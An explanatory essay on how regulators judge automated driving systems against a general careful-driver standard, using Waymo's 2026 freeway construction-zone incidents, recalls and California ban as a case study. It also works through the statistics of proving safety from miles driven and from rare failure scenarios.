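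Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Each car must store data for this purpose. Monitoring can also pick up warning signs before anyone is hurt. The European Commission presented an analysis of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large study of human drivers, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The analysis tested how well simple measurements distinguish crashes from normal driving. Distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883, where guessing would score 0.5. This means that it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. However, a measurement based on distance would not register a car driving alone into an empty closed lane.

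### Who decides what a careful driver would do

The main argument for a general standard is that it covers situations nobody has listed, such as a burst water main or a loose horse. It also suits different technologies, since the authority judges how the car drives rather than which sensors or software it uses. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American vehicle-licensing officials, supported the draft's preference for performance requirements over prescriptive ones. Courts have long judged human drivers by a similar standard of reasonable care, without a complete list of careless acts.

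The objection is that the standard leaves the specification problem to the assessor. Somebody has to work out what a "competent and careful" driver would have done before any trajectory can be classified. The manufacturer makes the first attempt. Proposed UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* asks manufacturers to explain how they apply the standard, and does not presume that any approach is better than another. They can compare the car with a model of a driver or with data on real drivers, or describe the behaviour expected in each situation.

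The choice of model driver can change the result. The model driver in Regulation 157 needs about 17 metres to avoid the van. If another manufacturer's model takes 1.25 seconds to start braking instead of 0.75, its driver needs about 22 metres. When the van cuts in 20 metres ahead, only the first driver avoids it, so a car that crashes there fails the comparison with the first model but passes the comparison with the second. Both models are numerical rules of the kind the general standard was meant to replace, but now the manufacturer chooses the numbers and the assessor has to notice if they are too lenient. Under Regulation 185, a lenient approval in one country can also count in others.

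It is not even fully settled whom the car must protect. In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision.

In September 2026 the United Kingdom reported that Regulation 185 contains requirements with no matching assessment and assessments with no matching requirement. Japan has raised the related problem that when a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing the manoeuvre, it is hard to see how the model reaches a decision or to find the cause of an accident. A safety case for such a car therefore has to rely more on test results, which cover only the situations tested.

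These weaknesses are serious, but the general standard still imposes requirements. An assessor can reject an argument that ignores an obvious hazard, whereas a car that passes every test in a fixed catalogue has met all the catalogue's requirements. The UN group has published guidance and started workshops to make authorities' decisions more consistent. This will probably produce a growing collection of worked cases, much as court decisions do for reasonable care.

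### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars had 13 reported incidents involving freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and issued a recall. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that it had begun to resume them by 29 July, starting in Phoenix.

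The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, police were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock on Highway 280 in San Francisco when a Waymo car tried to get past them and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

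On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes the department as calling the operations an "imminent hazard" because cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets, but its cars continued to run on ordinary streets.

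Waymo then announced two recalls on 20 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. The other concerned *manual traffic control*, because cars had failed to stay stopped when police directed them by hand. Waymo had fixed this fault in software before filing the recall. By 30 November it had no final remedy for the closed lanes and was keeping the cars off freeways.

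"A freeway lane closed for construction" was a known hazardous scenario after May, and any test catalogue could have included it, so a missing entry cannot explain the November incidents. But the phrase covers countless arrangements of cones, signs, lorries and workers, and a car may handle those its engineers have tested but not the next one. Unlike Eurisko, the car was not searching for gaps in its rules, but it could still meet untested layouts because road crews create new ones every night.

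School buses may be another example. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped buses. In November 2026 the federal safety regulator, NHTSA, began to examine whether the software fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the fix. This suggests the fix may not have worked, although more cars on the road and closer attention would also produce more reports.

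The driving in the freeway incidents clearly failed the general standard. A competent and careful driver does not enter a closed lane or use the shoulder to overtake a police roadblock, and we can conclude this without defining "roadblock". However, judging the behaviour afterwards is much easier than predicting it. To predict it, an assessor who read Waymo's safety case in July would have had to ask about rolling roadblocks, or notice that the evidence on closures covered too few layouts.

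California's response was similar to what the UN rules intend for cars already in use. Officials learned of the incidents, restricted the cars and left the company to prove that it had solved the problem. The restriction came before anyone was hurt, but after more than 20 incidents in the year. NHTSA is also considering guidance on work zones and on interactions with emergency responders, and will take comments until July 2027.

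A computer can easily enforce the freeway ban because a map shows which roads are freeways, whereas nobody has a formula for "a lane that workers have closed". Like the bouncing ball's shield, the ban is cautious, and blocks many safe journeys in order to exclude the dangerous ones. It does not cover closed lanes on ordinary streets.

### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to a company analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026.

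Chance is unlikely to explain a difference of that size. If human drivers would have had, say, 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, Waymo's cars had 180. Assuming crashes are independent, the 95 per cent margin of error on that count is about 26 either way, which puts the reduction between 79 and 85 per cent. The choice of which human drivers are used for comparison matters more. Waymo carried out the analysis itself, and the result depends on matching the roads correctly and on estimating how many minor human crashes go unreported.

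Deaths are much rarer, so they require far more driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how much in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same death rate r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet is no worse, this chance must be at most 5 per cent, which gives

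n = ln(20)/r = 2.996/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. Waymo's 270 million miles would fall just short even if nobody had died. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would have to be based on roughly 96 deaths.

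The calculation also assumes that the fleet stays the same. Waymo changes its software and runs two generations of its driving system, so some of the miles were driven by cars that have since changed. The 1.09 figure is an average that includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers, so a fleet could match it without driving as well as a competent, careful person.

### Failures that the average hides

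Even a precise average can conceal a serious fault in a rare situation. Suppose a certain kind of lane closure occurs once in every million miles, the car always drives into it, and one such entry in ten injures somebody. Over 270 million miles, the fleet would enter 270 closures and cause 27 injury crashes. If it would otherwise have had 180, the total rises to 207. That is still 79 per cent fewer than the 1,000 expected from human drivers, compared with 82 per cent fewer without the fault.

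The 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November happened after the analysis ended, but including them would not have changed the crash figures, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in them. A crash count records only entries into the failure set, and a car moving among road workers may be one unlucky step away from it. Freeways also probably account for a small share of the 270 million miles, because by June Waymo had offered public freeway rides for only about half a year, with a pause from May.

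Driverless cars that run the same software can also make the same mistake together. The three cars near Burlingame, for example, may all have misread the same cones. Human drivers who reach a closure usually judge it separately, so one driver's error does not make the next driver's much more likely. The formula for deaths treats crashes as independent, so it understates the chance of several at once.

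To find out how a car behaves at closures, engineers have to count closures instead of miles. If the car handles 299 randomly chosen closures correctly, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails at fewer than 1 per cent of closures, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. At one closure per million miles, encountering 299 would take about 299 million miles of ordinary driving. A test track could provide them much sooner, but if they all had the same layout, the results would be weak evidence of how the car handles other layouts.
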